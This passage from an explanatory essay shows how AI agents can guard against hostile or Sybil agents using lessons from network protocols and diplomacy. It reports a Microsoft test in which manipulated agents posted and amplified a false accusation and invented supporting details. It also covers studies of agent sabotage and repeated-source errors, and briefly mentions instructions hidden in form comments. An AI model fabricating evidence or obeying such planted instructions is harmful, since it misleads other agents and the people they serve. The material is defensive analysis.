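Agents that really are separate can also mislead. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false warning that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Other agents made up supporting details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread a "vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.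 Verifying each commenter's identity would have done little to stop this, because the attacker had mostly relied on genuine agents belonging to other principals. Those agents had no evidence except what they had read in the thread or invented.

### Counting sources instead of voices

Suppose the purchasing agent gives a claim a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. It then receives three confirmations, each four times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. If the three are independent, the odds become 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 to 4, or 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.94. If all three repeat one source, only the first counts, so the odds become 4 to 4 and the probability is 0.5. An advance payment that needs a probability of 0.83 is therefore sensible only if the three are independent.

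Microsoft's co-auditors provided even less evidence than one source would. They would have confirmed the audit whether or not it was real, so their confirmations should have left the probability at 0.2. An agent can ask whether it would have received a confirmation even if the claim were false. This is often the case when the sender has chosen the witness.

An agent can't tell from the reports alone how many sources there are. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time. The claim has a probability of 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first and 0.845 if it is independent. The agent may see the same words in both cases, so no rule based only on the words can give the right probability in both.

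Bara also tested what happens when a system ignores this. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A program then combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that fell to 26%, because the range was far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the range contained the true figure 93% of the time, compared with 40% for 16 estimates from one memo.

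Repeated readings of a memo aren't always worthless, since a second reader may catch something the first missed. In Bara's model, m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the share of their error that they have in common. If ρ is 0, every report counts in full, and if it is 1, they count as one report between them. In the experiment, the reports shared any error in the memo, and the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. Together these put ρ at about 0.81, so the 32 reports were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Agents with different principals can share errors in this way if they run on the same model, even if they have never exchanged a message.

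Differences in wording are a poor guide to whether reports come from independent sources. Bara tried a program that grouped similar reports and counted each group as one source. Changing how the reports were presented shifted its average count by 1.4 groups, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by only 0.04. An attacker who asks a language model for three differently worded letters would probably get past such a filter.

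Adding a vote or a judge may not help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting, and still did so when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper recommends recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added, so later readers can tell a new fact from a repeated interpretation.

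Several independent witnesses can help an agent check a claim. Wolitzky describes a case in which two informed senders both want to avoid the same response from the receiver. If the receiver threatens that response whenever their reports differ, each does best to tell the truth as long as the other does. This fails if the senders can agree on a story beforehand, as Sybil identities can because one party controls them all. The purchasing agent should therefore choose its own witnesses, such as the supplier's office at the address on file or a customer the sender didn't name, and ask them how they know.

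### Using what a check reveals

Identifying a hostile agent helps only if it leads to better decisions. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), using negotiations among five parties over projects with five disputed issues. A deal needed four of the five votes. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail but had to give plausible reasons for its votes. The same parties played 20 games, and after each game they scored how much they trusted one another. They carried only these scores into the next game.

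By the fifth game of the main setting, honest agents trusted the saboteur less than any other party in 82.5 to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. But agents given only their trust scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents given no scores. Agreement rose only when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, and then by up to 23 percentage points.

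Better detection doesn't explain the improvement. In one setting, the researchers gave guided agents the scores that Grok 4.1 Fast agents had formed without guidance, and agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. With the same guidance but random scores, agreement did not change significantly, so the agents needed both the information and guidance on how to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but gained less, and often ignored its own scores when voting.

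In most of the failed games, one honest party held out for better terms and rejected an acceptable deal alongside the saboteur. A deal could pass with one rejection but not two, so the honest party's vote decided the outcome. That party usually knew who the saboteur was, but it almost never noticed that its own vote had become decisive. It should have assumed the saboteur would vote no and been more willing to accept the others' offers.

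The experiment had a single saboteur, which kept the same name throughout and did not adapt after being detected. An unknown agent could return under another name, and the others would have to start scoring it again from the neutral 0.5.

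## Risking little until the other side has proved something

A web server gets requests from unknown machines all day and can't investigate each one before it replies. Engineers have therefore designed protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange messages, so that a server risks little on a machine until it has shown something about itself. Attackers have probed these designs for thirty years, so the ones still in use are a good source of rules for other agents.

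### Storing nothing for a caller that may not exist

TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, opens each connection with three messages. The caller sends a SYN, the server answers with a SYN-ACK, and the caller confirms with an ACK. The FreeBSD Foundation's *Adventures in TCP/IP* explains that early servers set aside memory for every SYN without even checking the caller's address.

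An attacker could therefore send SYNs from forged addresses and never complete a connection. *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* (Eddy, 2007) reports that servers typically had room for between half a dozen and several dozen unfinished connections, and might keep each one for 75 seconds. If a server had room for 60, an attacker could shut out almost everyone else with just 60 tiny messages every 75 seconds. Making room for more connections only made the attacker send more messages, and shortening the wait also cut off legitimate clients with slow connections.

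In September 1996 an attack of this kind shut down the mail service of Panix, a New York internet provider. In *SYN cookies*, Bernstein quotes a security handbook's advice to victims: "There is little you can do in these situations." Bernstein proposed a solution ten days after the attack began.

Every SYN-ACK contains a 32-bit starting number, which the server can choose freely. With a SYN cookie, the server calculates this number from information it can check later. In the version Eddy describes, five bits come from a counter that advances every 64 seconds, three bits record a setting for the connection, and the other 24 come from a secret function of the counter and both sides' addresses. The server combines these bits with the caller's starting number, sends the result and stores nothing.

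An honest caller's ACK repeats the number. The server then runs the secret function again on the caller's address and recent counter values. If the result matches, the server opens the connection and recovers the setting from the number. If a caller forges its address, the SYN-ACK goes to the forged address, so the caller never sees the number and would need millions of guesses to hit a valid one.

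Cookies also have drawbacks for honest callers. A cookie has no room for some of the options that make connections fast. If the final ACK gets lost, the server has no record of the caller, and the caller may wait for a greeting the server never sends. Eddy therefore recommended turning cookies on only when needed. The rest of the time, a server can keep a small record of each caller, which took 160 bytes instead of 736 in one system.

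A valid cookie shows only that the caller can receive messages at its address, so an attacker with many hijacked computers can pass the check by using those computers' real addresses. The purchasing agent could still use this method when an unknown supplier's agent asks it to reserve a delivery slot. It could send a code to the supplier's address on file and reserve nothing until the code comes back.

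### Replying in proportion

Forged addresses can also harm a third party. Suppose a server answers a 100-byte request with 5,000 bytes. If an attacker sends 10 megabits of requests a second with a victim's address on them, the server sends the victim 500 megabits a second, 50 times what the attacker sent. The victim sees only the server's address.

The IETF's *QUIC*, the standard for a newer alternative to TCP, limits this multiplication. Until a server has validated a caller's address, it may send that address at most three times the data it has received from there. The same attacker could then direct at most 30 megabits a second at the victim. The caller's first message must be at least 1,200 bytes long, with padding if necessary, so the server can always send up to 3,600 bytes in reply. Allowing the server to send only as much as it has received would end the amplification, but the server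 has a lot to send at the start, including the certificate that proves its identity.

The limit ends once the caller sends a message that it could have produced only after receiving the server's reply. To get proof sooner, a server can send just a token and wait for the caller to return it, which adds a round trip. It can also issue a token for the caller's next visit, so a returning caller skips the wait. The IETF wants such tokens to expire and, if possible, to work only once. The limit applies again if the caller's address has changed.

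The QUIC network protocol requires each side to answer when the other tests its address. *Exploiting QUIC's Path Validation* (Seemann, 2023) describes how an attacker could use these tests to make any program that followed the standard consume unlimited memory.

An agent should likewise put effort into dealing with an unverified stranger in proportion to the effort the stranger has made. If a one-line message asks the purchasing agent to email forty technical drawings to a third company, the agent should first find out whether that company wants them. It should also limit how many questions about its identity it answers, since each answer may take a call to a language model that its principal pays for.

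### Small costs for strangers

Address checks don't stop spam, because a spammer's computer can also receive replies. Harris (2003), in *The Next Step in the Spam Control War*, proposed "greylisting", in which the mail server temporarily rejects a message from an unfamiliar source and accepts it if the sender tries again later. Kucherawy and Crocker (2012), in *Email Greylisting*, explain that the email standard expects senders to retry, but spamming software usually moves on to the next address because spammers care more about volume than reliability.

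In *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003), a mailing-list discussion, Harris announced that the method was over 97% effective in tests on a few small mail systems, each with fewer than 100 users.

The spammer loses deliveries but does no extra work, while honest senders have to retry and their recipients have to wait. Kucherawy and Crocker report that some popular mail programs wait an hour or more before trying again, and a few never do, so the message is lost. A company that retries from a different server may look like a new sender each time. In *New proposal for spam blocking*, a critic asked what would happen to very large mail servers if everyone made senders retry, and Harris replied that the system soon starts letting regular senders through. A later objection in the discussion was that a provider sending 500 million messages a day would have to resend many of them and hold them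 far longer. Letting regular senders through should spare large providers most of this extra load, but people who write for the first time, or only once a year, still have to wait.

beejaybee (2003) warned in *Spam blocking with greylisting* that spammers could also learn to retry. Harris had expected this and thought it would help other defences, because a spammer who has to come back gives blacklists time to record the address. By 2012 some spamming software got past greylisting, but much of it still did not. LWN, the website that carries beejaybee's comment, now requires a small extra step from strangers itself. Automated programs that copy its pages have overloaded it, so only visitors without accounts have to click a button to see comments.

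A client puzzle makes strangers use computing time before a server commits anything to them. In the Host Identity Protocol, an example Eddy gives, the server reserves nothing until the caller has solved a puzzle. Typically, the caller must find a number that gives a result starting with 20 zero bits when a standard function scrambles it together with some text from the server. Finding the number takes about a million tries on average, but the server can check it in one.

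A computer that makes a million tries a second solves the puzzle in about one second, which barely delays someone opening one connection but greatly slows someone opening thousands. But an old phone that is ten times slower needs ten seconds, while an attacker with 1,000 hijacked computers can open 1,000 connections a second.

Both methods burden bulk senders, so they do little against a thief who has chosen one company and is willing to wait. The purchasing agent could ask every new supplier to fill in a short form, and exempt suppliers it already knows. This would reduce junk mail, but the agent shouldn't take a completed form as evidence of honesty.

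### Why BitTorrent tries strangers at random

BitTorrent lets people downloading the same large file send pieces of it to each other. Each person's program, called a peer, would save capacity by receiving pieces and sending none. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes the "choking" algorithm meant to discourage this.

A peer uploads to only a few others at a time, four by default, and "chokes" the rest (temporarily refuses to upload to them). Every ten seconds, it gives all but one of its upload slots to the peers that have recently sent it data the fastest. The remaining slot goes to a peer chosen at random, regardless of speed, and passes to another every 30 seconds.

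Without the random slot, a newcomer with no pieces to offer would have trouble getting its first one. Two peers that had never traded would each wait for the other to begin. Established peers would also miss better partners. If a peer's three regular partners each send it 20 kilobytes a second, it can't discover that a fourth would send 50 unless it or the fourth peer uploads first. Cohen chose 30 seconds because this gives the new partner time to reciprocate and both sides time to reach full speed. He compares the trial to cooperating on the first move of a prisoner's dilemma.

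A peer risks little in a trial, and it can check each piece it receives against a fingerprint published with the file. But a peer that never uploads can still collect trials from many others. Sirivianos, Park and colleagues built such a free-rider in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*. It asked for a new list of peers every 15 seconds, as if it had just arrived, and connected to all of them. Honest clients connected to at most 50 peers, while the free-rider knew of about 250 after two and a half minutes. If every peer chooses among 50 others for its random slot, a client with 50 connections gets about one trial at a time, and one with 250 gets about five. The free-rider also found more "seeders", peers that already have the whole file and upload without needing anything back.

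The table shows average download times for a 12-megabyte file shared among about 300 peers.

| Share of free-riders | Free-riders' time (seconds) | Honest clients' time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

When 10% of clients were free-riders, they benefited from cheating, and honest clients took 18% longer than they would have without free-riders. At 60%, honest clients finished sooner than the free-riders because they traded with each other, but they took more than twice as long as in a group with no free-riders. In 15 public downloads, which the researchers ran once each, the free-rider beat an honest client in 12.

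Free-riders did not benefit from disconnecting after each trial and reconnecting as new peers to erase their record. Their average time rose from 823 seconds to 852. Sirivianos and colleagues think the reconnections kept honest peers from finding each other, which slowed the spread of the file to everyone, including the free-riders.

A selfish peer can also upload just enough to keep its partners. For *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues built a client that did this. On a 1-megabit connection, its median gain in download performance was 70%. If every peer used the same strategy, average performance could fall below that of ordinary clients. *BitTorrent is an Auction* argues that peers are bidding for upload slots, which would explain why a peer gains by bidding no more than it must.

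Even so, each peer loses little, because it gives strangers only one slot however many are waiting. The purchasing agent should copy both this limit and the random trial. It needs to try new suppliers occasionally, or it may never find one better than those it has. But if it only limited each trial order to 5, a thief with 400 names could still take 2,000, so it also needs a single budget for all its trials.

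### How tolerant should a receiver be?

A server also has to decide what to do with messages that break the rules. In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel advised programmers to make their software "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Engineers call this the robustness principle and often shorten the second half to "be liberal in what you accept".

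*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains why this suited early networks. Specifications were imperfect, and Postel himself warned that readers might interpret his text differently. Tolerance let programs built on slightly different interpretations work together, so people could start using the network and learn from its faults.

But a tolerated mistake can become permanent. If other programs correct an error without reporting it, its author may never hear about it, and every new program has to make the same correction. Workarounds can spread the same way. Some widely used web servers dropped a secure connection if the caller's opening message ended with an empty optional field, called an extension. Because so many servers had this fault, other programs had to end their messages with something else.

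Tolerance can also create security holes, especially when two programs interpret the same faulty message differently. Suppose a company's spending check reads an invoice for "1.200" as 1.2, while its payment program reads it as 1,200. A thief who notices this can get a large payment past the check.

Thomson and Schinazi still want software to survive bugs and attacks, but they object to silently accepting input that the specification doesn't cover. They recommend "active maintenance", in which programmers report such cases, fix the faulty software and revise the specification if it was unclear. Until then, a receiver should usually reject the message and explain the error to whoever made it, which they call "virtuous intolerance". A new program that fails immediately is likely to get fixed before anyone depends on its mistakes. They make an exception for some replies to unverified senders,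 because an attacker could direct a flood of error messages at somebody else.

An agent can also be too strict. BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, originally required a network to reset its whole session with a neighbour after one invalid update. Many operators ignored this rule and stopped using only the affected route. The standard later added milder responses and specified which to use for each kind of error.

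Thomson named an early draft "postel-was-wrong", but the dispute isn't entirely settled. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet standards, approved the final document with broad but not unanimous support, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied everywhere. Thomson and Schinazi themselves limit the advice to software that people can update.

The purchasing agent has an easier choice because it can usually ask. If a quotation doesn't give a currency, a language model should ask which one the supplier meant, even though it may be able to guess. An honest supplier can answer in a minute and include the currency next time.

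### A ladder of exposure

The purchasing agent can apply these rules in steps. Each step puts more at risk and requires more from the supplier beforehand. The amounts are invented and use the same scale as before.

| What the company does | Most it can lose | What the supplier must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Gives public information | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Says how many parts it needs | 1 | Show that it receives messages at the address it claims |
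| Prepays a small order | 5 | Send a complete quotation and confirm it through the address on file |
| Gives credit by paying for larger orders in advance | 50 | Deliver several small orders properly |

Paying in advance is a form of credit, because the supplier owes the company goods until it delivers them. A cautious supplier would prefer that new customers pay first and only established customers pay later. If both sides insisted that the other go first, they would never trade. The small prepaid order lets them start, much as the random slot does for two BitTorrent peers. Because it caps the loss at 5, the company can also accept a supplier that is less likely to be honest.

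QUIC's factor of three would be a poor guide to how quickly credit should grow. Suppose the company paid in advance for up to three times the value of the goods it had already received. After a delivery worth 5, it would risk 15, and after another worth 15, it would risk 60. But the company paid for those deliveries, so a thief could reach 60 without giving anything away. One good delivery also doesn't establish that the next will be good, so the company can't safely drop its limit after one success, as QUIC does. QUIC's limit depends only on whether the caller can receive messages at its address, which a single successful check establishes.

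The company should therefore keep the credit it gives the supplier below the value of the future business the supplier would lose by cheating. A thief who plans to disappear doesn't care about future business, so the company must also be able to afford the loss.

The agent sometimes needs to return a supplier to a lower level of trust. When a QUIC connection seems to have moved to a new address, the receiving side tests both the old address and the new one, in case an attacker has diverted the messages. Similarly, if the supplier's agent announces a new bank account, the purchasing agent should confirm the change through the contact details it already had, and pay nothing into the new account until it has done so.

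### Where the comparison with protocols fails

A server can check a SYN cookie's validity with a calculation, but the purchasing agent can't check a letter that way because natural language has no fixed grammar. "Please send the usual payment to our new office" is good English whether an honest supplier or a thief wrote it. Thomson and Schinazi's strictness depends on a specification, which business letters don't have.

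The company can create a small specification of its own by requiring suppliers to enter prices, currencies and delivery dates in a form. An ordinary program can then reject an order with a missing or impossible entry. But a box for comments would still accept any text, including instructions aimed at the language model that reads it. The program that places orders should therefore use only the checked entries.

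Some disclosures also can't be undone. A server recovers the memory it set aside for an unfinished connection when that connection expires, but a company can't take back its account details once a thief has them. Its agent therefore shouldn't share those details at any stage, however good the supplier's record.

Less sensitive facts can become dangerous when combined. The name of the person who approves invoices, the usual delivery day and the number of the last order may each seem harmless, but together they would help a thief write a convincing false invoice. Before answering another question, the purchasing agent should consider what a thief could do with everything it has already disclosed, including to other strangers, since Sybil identities can share what they learn.

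## How diplomacy deals with hostile envoys

A commander who sees an enemy officer approaching under a white flag knows that the officer serves a hostile principal, but may still want to hear him because he may be bringing an offer to surrender or exchange prisoners. States have worked out rules for such meetings that let each side talk safely without having to believe what the other says.

### The flag of truce

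The main rules are in the Hague Regulations, an annex to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907). Under Article 32, a truce envoy is someone whom one side has authorised to communicate with the other and who advances with a white flag. The envoy is inviolable, meaning the enemy may not attack or capture him. The trumpeter, bugler or drummer, the flag-bearer and the interpreter who come with him are also inviolable.

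An envoy is inviolable, but under Article 33 the commander does not have to receive every envoy and may take any steps needed to stop one from gathering information, such as blindfolding him on the way in. If the envoy abuses his mission, the commander may detain him temporarily. Under Article 34, the envoy loses his inviolability only if there is clear and incontestable proof that he used his position to commit or provoke treachery.

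A commander needs no evidence to turn an envoy away, but he needs a great deal to treat him as an enemy soldier. This makes sense because blindfolding an honest envoy does him little harm, while shooting him by mistake kills him.

The earlier Lieber Code, which the jurist Francis Lieber wrote for the Union army in 1863, was harsher. It allowed commanders to admit envoys during a battle only as a very rare exception. Troops did not have to stop firing when a flag of truce appeared, and if they killed the bearer, his side had no grounds for complaint. A bearer who used the flag to collect military information counted as a spy, and the penalty was hanging. But Lieber urged great caution before convicting a bearer of spying. Punishing spies discourages others from misusing the flag, but if an army hangs honest bearers too, it will soon stop receiving messages.

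The U.S. Army's *美國陸軍戰場手冊 Field Manual 彙編 FM 27 10 第七章 交戰國非敵意關係* (2017), a Chinese and English edition of a 1956 manual, explains that a white flag means only that the troops who raise it wish to communicate. If a few soldiers raise it during a fight, they may be surrendering only themselves, and the troops near them may keep fighting. A commander should therefore make reasonably certain that the enemy commander authorised the flag before taking any important action based on it.

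### Why a false truce is worse than other tricks

The law of war allows a lot of deception. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations permits "ruses of war", such as building dummy tanks or broadcasting false plans. Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, quotes the Dutch jurist Bynkershoek, who thought every kind of deceit lawful except perfidy. Bynkershoek's example was a Dutch sea captain who offered the governor of the Canary Islands passage on his ship and then held him for ransom.

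Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines perfidy as leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. The first example on the ICRC's list is pretending to want to negotiate under a flag of truce. Using a dummy tank isn't perfidy, because it misleads the enemy about where the tanks are without exploiting his respect for the law.

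Wearing enemy uniforms is close to the limit of what the law allows. In 1944 the German commando Otto Skorzeny sent men in American uniforms behind American lines to seize bridges and road junctions, with instructions not to fight in disguise. A court tried Skorzeny and nine of his men after the war and acquitted them all. Jackson recounts that the court gave no reasons, but there was no evidence that the men had killed anyone while dressed as Americans.

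False truces get special treatment because they make other people's genuine messages harder to trust. Anyone can raise a white flag, so the flag alone doesn't show that an envoy is genuine. Suppose a commander gains 10 by receiving a genuine envoy and loses 90 if the flag is cover for an ambush. By the break-even formula, the commander should receive envoys only if more than 90% of flags are genuine. The commander should therefore receive them if one flag in 20 is false, but refuse them all if one in five is false, even though four out of five are genuine. The army that staged the ambushes keeps what it gained, but neither army can then use a white flag to arrange a surrender.

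*Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* similarly describes the rule's purpose as preventing bad-faith claims of protection from eroding the law, and argues that the current rules fail to do this. The Lieber Code shows how the erosion can happen. Lieber called it infamous to deceive an enemy with the flags that mark hospitals, and added that such deceit might be good cause for ignoring the flags, which would put the wounded in other hospitals at risk.

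The penalty for misusing a truce flag depends on the result. According to the Case Matrix Network, it is a crime before the International Criminal Court only if it causes death or serious injury. An army that raises the flag just to gain time for a retreat still breaks the law, as the American military course text *Treachery and Perfidy* points out, but it does not commit perfidy if nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result.

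These rules work best when both sides need the signal. Jackson describes insurgents who attacked an Iraqi police station in January 2011 with a bomb in an ambulance, killing five people and wounding 76. Fighters who have no marked ambulances lose less when police stop trusting ambulances, so the threat of losing the signal does little to deter them.

The Hague Regulations also distinguish a principal's misconduct from that of individuals. If one side seriously violates an armistice, the other may end it and, in an emergency, resume fighting at once. If private persons violate it on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. Without this distinction, a single civilian could restart a war that both governments wanted to stop. A company that receives a fraudulent message from a supplier's hijacked agent has a similar reason to complain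 to the supplier before ending the relationship.

### What an envoy can commit a state to

An ambassador arrives with a letter of credence, in which one head of state introduces the ambassador to another and asks the recipient to believe what the ambassador says on the sender's behalf. The letter establishes whom the ambassador represents, but it doesn't allow the ambassador to bind the sending state to treaties at the ambassador's own discretion.

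An envoy negotiating a treaty usually needs "full powers", which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a document in which a state's competent authority names someone to represent the state in negotiating a treaty, settling its text, consenting to be bound by it or doing some other act connected with it. Article 7 requires a negotiator to produce this document unless the states' practice or the circumstances show that they meant to do without it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers never need it. An ambassador can agree on the wording of a treaty with the host country without it, but normally needs it to give their state's consent to be bound.

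Under Article 8, a signature made without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The United Nations commission that drafted the convention collected some cases of this. In 1908 the American minister to Romania signed two conventions without proper authority. He had none for one, and he got full powers for the other by letting his government think he would sign a quite different treaty. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the naming of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorised him. The governments later ratified the agreements in both cases.

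A state can also confirm a signature through its conduct. If Sweden had never ratified the cheese convention but had demanded that other countries obey it, Sweden would have been bound under the commission's reasoning. Otherwise a state could wait to see whether an unauthorised treaty was profitable and disown it only if it wasn't.

The commission thought it more likely in practice that a negotiator would have some authority but exceed it. Persia once tried to disown the Treaty of Erzerum of 1847 because its representative had accepted an explanatory note without permission. Under Article 47 of the convention, a state can't escape a treaty because its negotiator exceeded a limit on their authority to consent, unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand. The rule resembles apparent authority in American agency law.

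As another safeguard, many treaties bind a state only when it ratifies them, often months after its negotiator's signature settles the text. In the meantime, the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification gives the principal a chance to catch a negotiator's mistake, but it also lets a state's politicians reject a bargain after the other side has made its concessions.

An equivalent rule for the supplier's agent would treat any discount above the limit in its mandate as only a proposal until the supplier confirms it through the address on file. Until then, the purchasing agent could discuss the discount but should not cancel its order with another supplier.

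### Consent, expulsion and reciprocity

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) protects diplomats even more strongly than the Hague Regulations protect truce envoys. The host country may not arrest or detain a diplomat, and it generally can't prosecute one, even for a serious crime, unless the diplomat's own government waives the immunity. This can let even a killer escape prosecution. In April 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London fired at a demonstration and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain broke off relations with Libya but let the people in the embassy go home.

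In exchange, the host country has a lot of control over whom it admits and how long they stay. Under Article 4, the sending state must get the host's consent before it appoints an ambassador, and the host need not explain a refusal. Under Article 9, the host may at any time declare a diplomat *persona non grata* (an unwelcome person) without giving reasons. The sending state must then recall the diplomat. If it doesn't, the host may stop recognising that person as a member of the mission.

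The right to expel a diplomat without giving reasons is useful when the host suspects spying. Proving the charge might expose an informant, and arguing about it could take years. Because the diplomat is sent home rather than imprisoned, the host can act on a suspicion that would never convince a court. In 1980, when Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage, the International Court of Justice ruled that alleged spying could not justify this. The court held that diplomatic law already provided remedies for such abuses, and that Iran could have expelled the staff or broken off relations.

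Reciprocity helps keep the system going, since almost every host also has diplomats abroad. Article 47 forbids discrimination between states, but it lets a host apply a rule restrictively to a state that does the same to the host's diplomats. The host can't respond to a violation by taking hostages.

Expulsions tend to follow the same logic. On March 14, 2018, Britain announced that it would expel 23 Russian diplomats over the poisoning in Salisbury of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Russia denied responsibility and three days later expelled 23 British diplomats. It also closed the British consulate in St Petersburg and stopped the work of the British Council, a cultural organisation. Later that month the United States expelled 60 Russian diplomats and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. Russia responded by expelling 60 Americans and closing the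 American consulate in St Petersburg.

Because the numbers of expulsions matched, each government could easily interpret the other's reply and had a natural place to stop. The embassies stayed open. But Russia's reply to Britain went somewhat further than Britain's original measure, and the exchange did not resolve the dispute over the poisoning. If Britain was right about who was responsible, Russia also faced no greater penalty for its expulsions than it would have if Britain had accused it unjustly. Matching an opponent's actions limits a quarrel only if both sides agree on which actions to count, and they often disagree about which one started it.

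### Small concessions, announced in advance

If two hostile states only match each other's actions, neither has a way to begin improving relations. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed one in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT.

One side announces that it will make a series of small concessions to reduce tension. It describes each one in advance, carries it out on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing, and invites a response without specifying what it must be. The other side should be able to verify each concession. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side resists firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position, then tries again. Throughout, the first side keeps enough military strength to retaliate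 against a nuclear attack, so no single concession can be fatal.

Announcing the plan matters because a hostile government tends to see an unexplained concession as weakness or a trick. Carrying it out without waiting for a bargain avoids a deadlock in which each side insists that the other go first. The purchasing company's small prepaid order to a new supplier works similarly, although the company gets something in return.

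The usual evidence for GRIT comes from 1963. On June 10, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Premier Khrushchev soon announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Later in June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere but underground. In 1967, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment".

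The episode was a badly controlled experiment. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and they had already agreed to hold the test-ban talks that Kennedy announced in the same speech. The opening concessions were also small, since neither side gave up weapons it badly needed. They may have helped the talks along, but the treaty could well have happened without them.

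Laboratory games provide better control. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed them in 1978 and found broad support for Osgood's advice, including stating one's intentions and then acting on them. But most of the players were students with little to lose, and none had to answer to military commanders or voters.

Sometimes the other side doesn't reciprocate. In August 1985 the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials replied that the Soviets had just finished a busy round of tests and could easily pause. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

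Critics also object that GRIT assumes the hostility comes largely from fear and misunderstanding. A state that wants its neighbour's territory will accept each concession and wait for the next. Osgood's limits on the size of each step keep this from becoming a disaster, but they don't make such a state cooperate. A side following GRIT therefore needs to decide in advance how much it is willing to concede to find out which kind of opponent it has.

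### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was a much larger bargain that relied very little on trust. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

Each side began by giving the other a list of its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice. Once an inspection team had arrived in the country and named a site, the host had nine hours to take the team there, which left little time to hide a missile and its launcher. Each side could make 20 of these short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next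 five, and 10 for the last five.

The Soviet Union was still allowed to build the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived outside the factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, X-raying containers if necessary. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. The inspectors had immunities like a diplomat's, because a host that could arrest them could stop them from finding anything.

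The treaty is strong evidence that rivals can cooperate when each can check the other's conduct, though it also took political leaders who wanted an agreement. But the inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Even if the inspections had continued, visits to declared sites might not have found a missile developed somewhere else. Verification covers only what the parties agreed to show each other, so a party that wants to cheat has good reason to do it elsewhere.

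### Where software agents differ from envoys

A truce envoy comes from the enemy's lines, and an ambassador takes up a post only after the host has agreed, so the receiving side knows whom each one represents. The purchasing agent may not know which principal sent a message, or whether the address behind it will exist tomorrow. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a NATO-accredited research centre's legal analysis of cyber deception, first establishes that two states are at war, then considers whether their online deception amounts to perfidy or misuse of protected signals. Those rules don't cover an anonymous thief's agent in peacetime, so the company would have to rely on the law of fraud and on finding the thief.

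The diplomatic rules that depend on both sides expecting to deal with each other again are the least useful against such an agent. A thief has no diplomats for the company to expel in return, and a thief who changes names after every fraud doesn't need the company's goodwill. Under GRIT, the company would make a series of small concessions to the thief and get nothing back.

Blocking a software agent also achieves less than expelling a diplomat, because the agent can be copied. When a government expels a diplomat, the sending state has to find and train a replacement. If the company blocks one copy of an agent, the agent's operator can start another in seconds. The company would do better to suspend the credential that all the copies use or, if it knows the principal, to stop dealing with that principal's agents until the problem is fixed. This can punish honest agents too, for instance when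 a thousand unrelated firms use the same sales program. The company should therefore block the narrowest group that includes the offender.

Other diplomatic rules don't depend on the agents meeting again, and the purchasing agent can follow them without knowing whether a visiting agent is honest. It can decline to receive a message without explaining why, limit what the visiting agent can see, ask for proof of its mandate, and treat anything beyond that mandate as void until the principal confirms it. It can be polite throughout, much as Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return.

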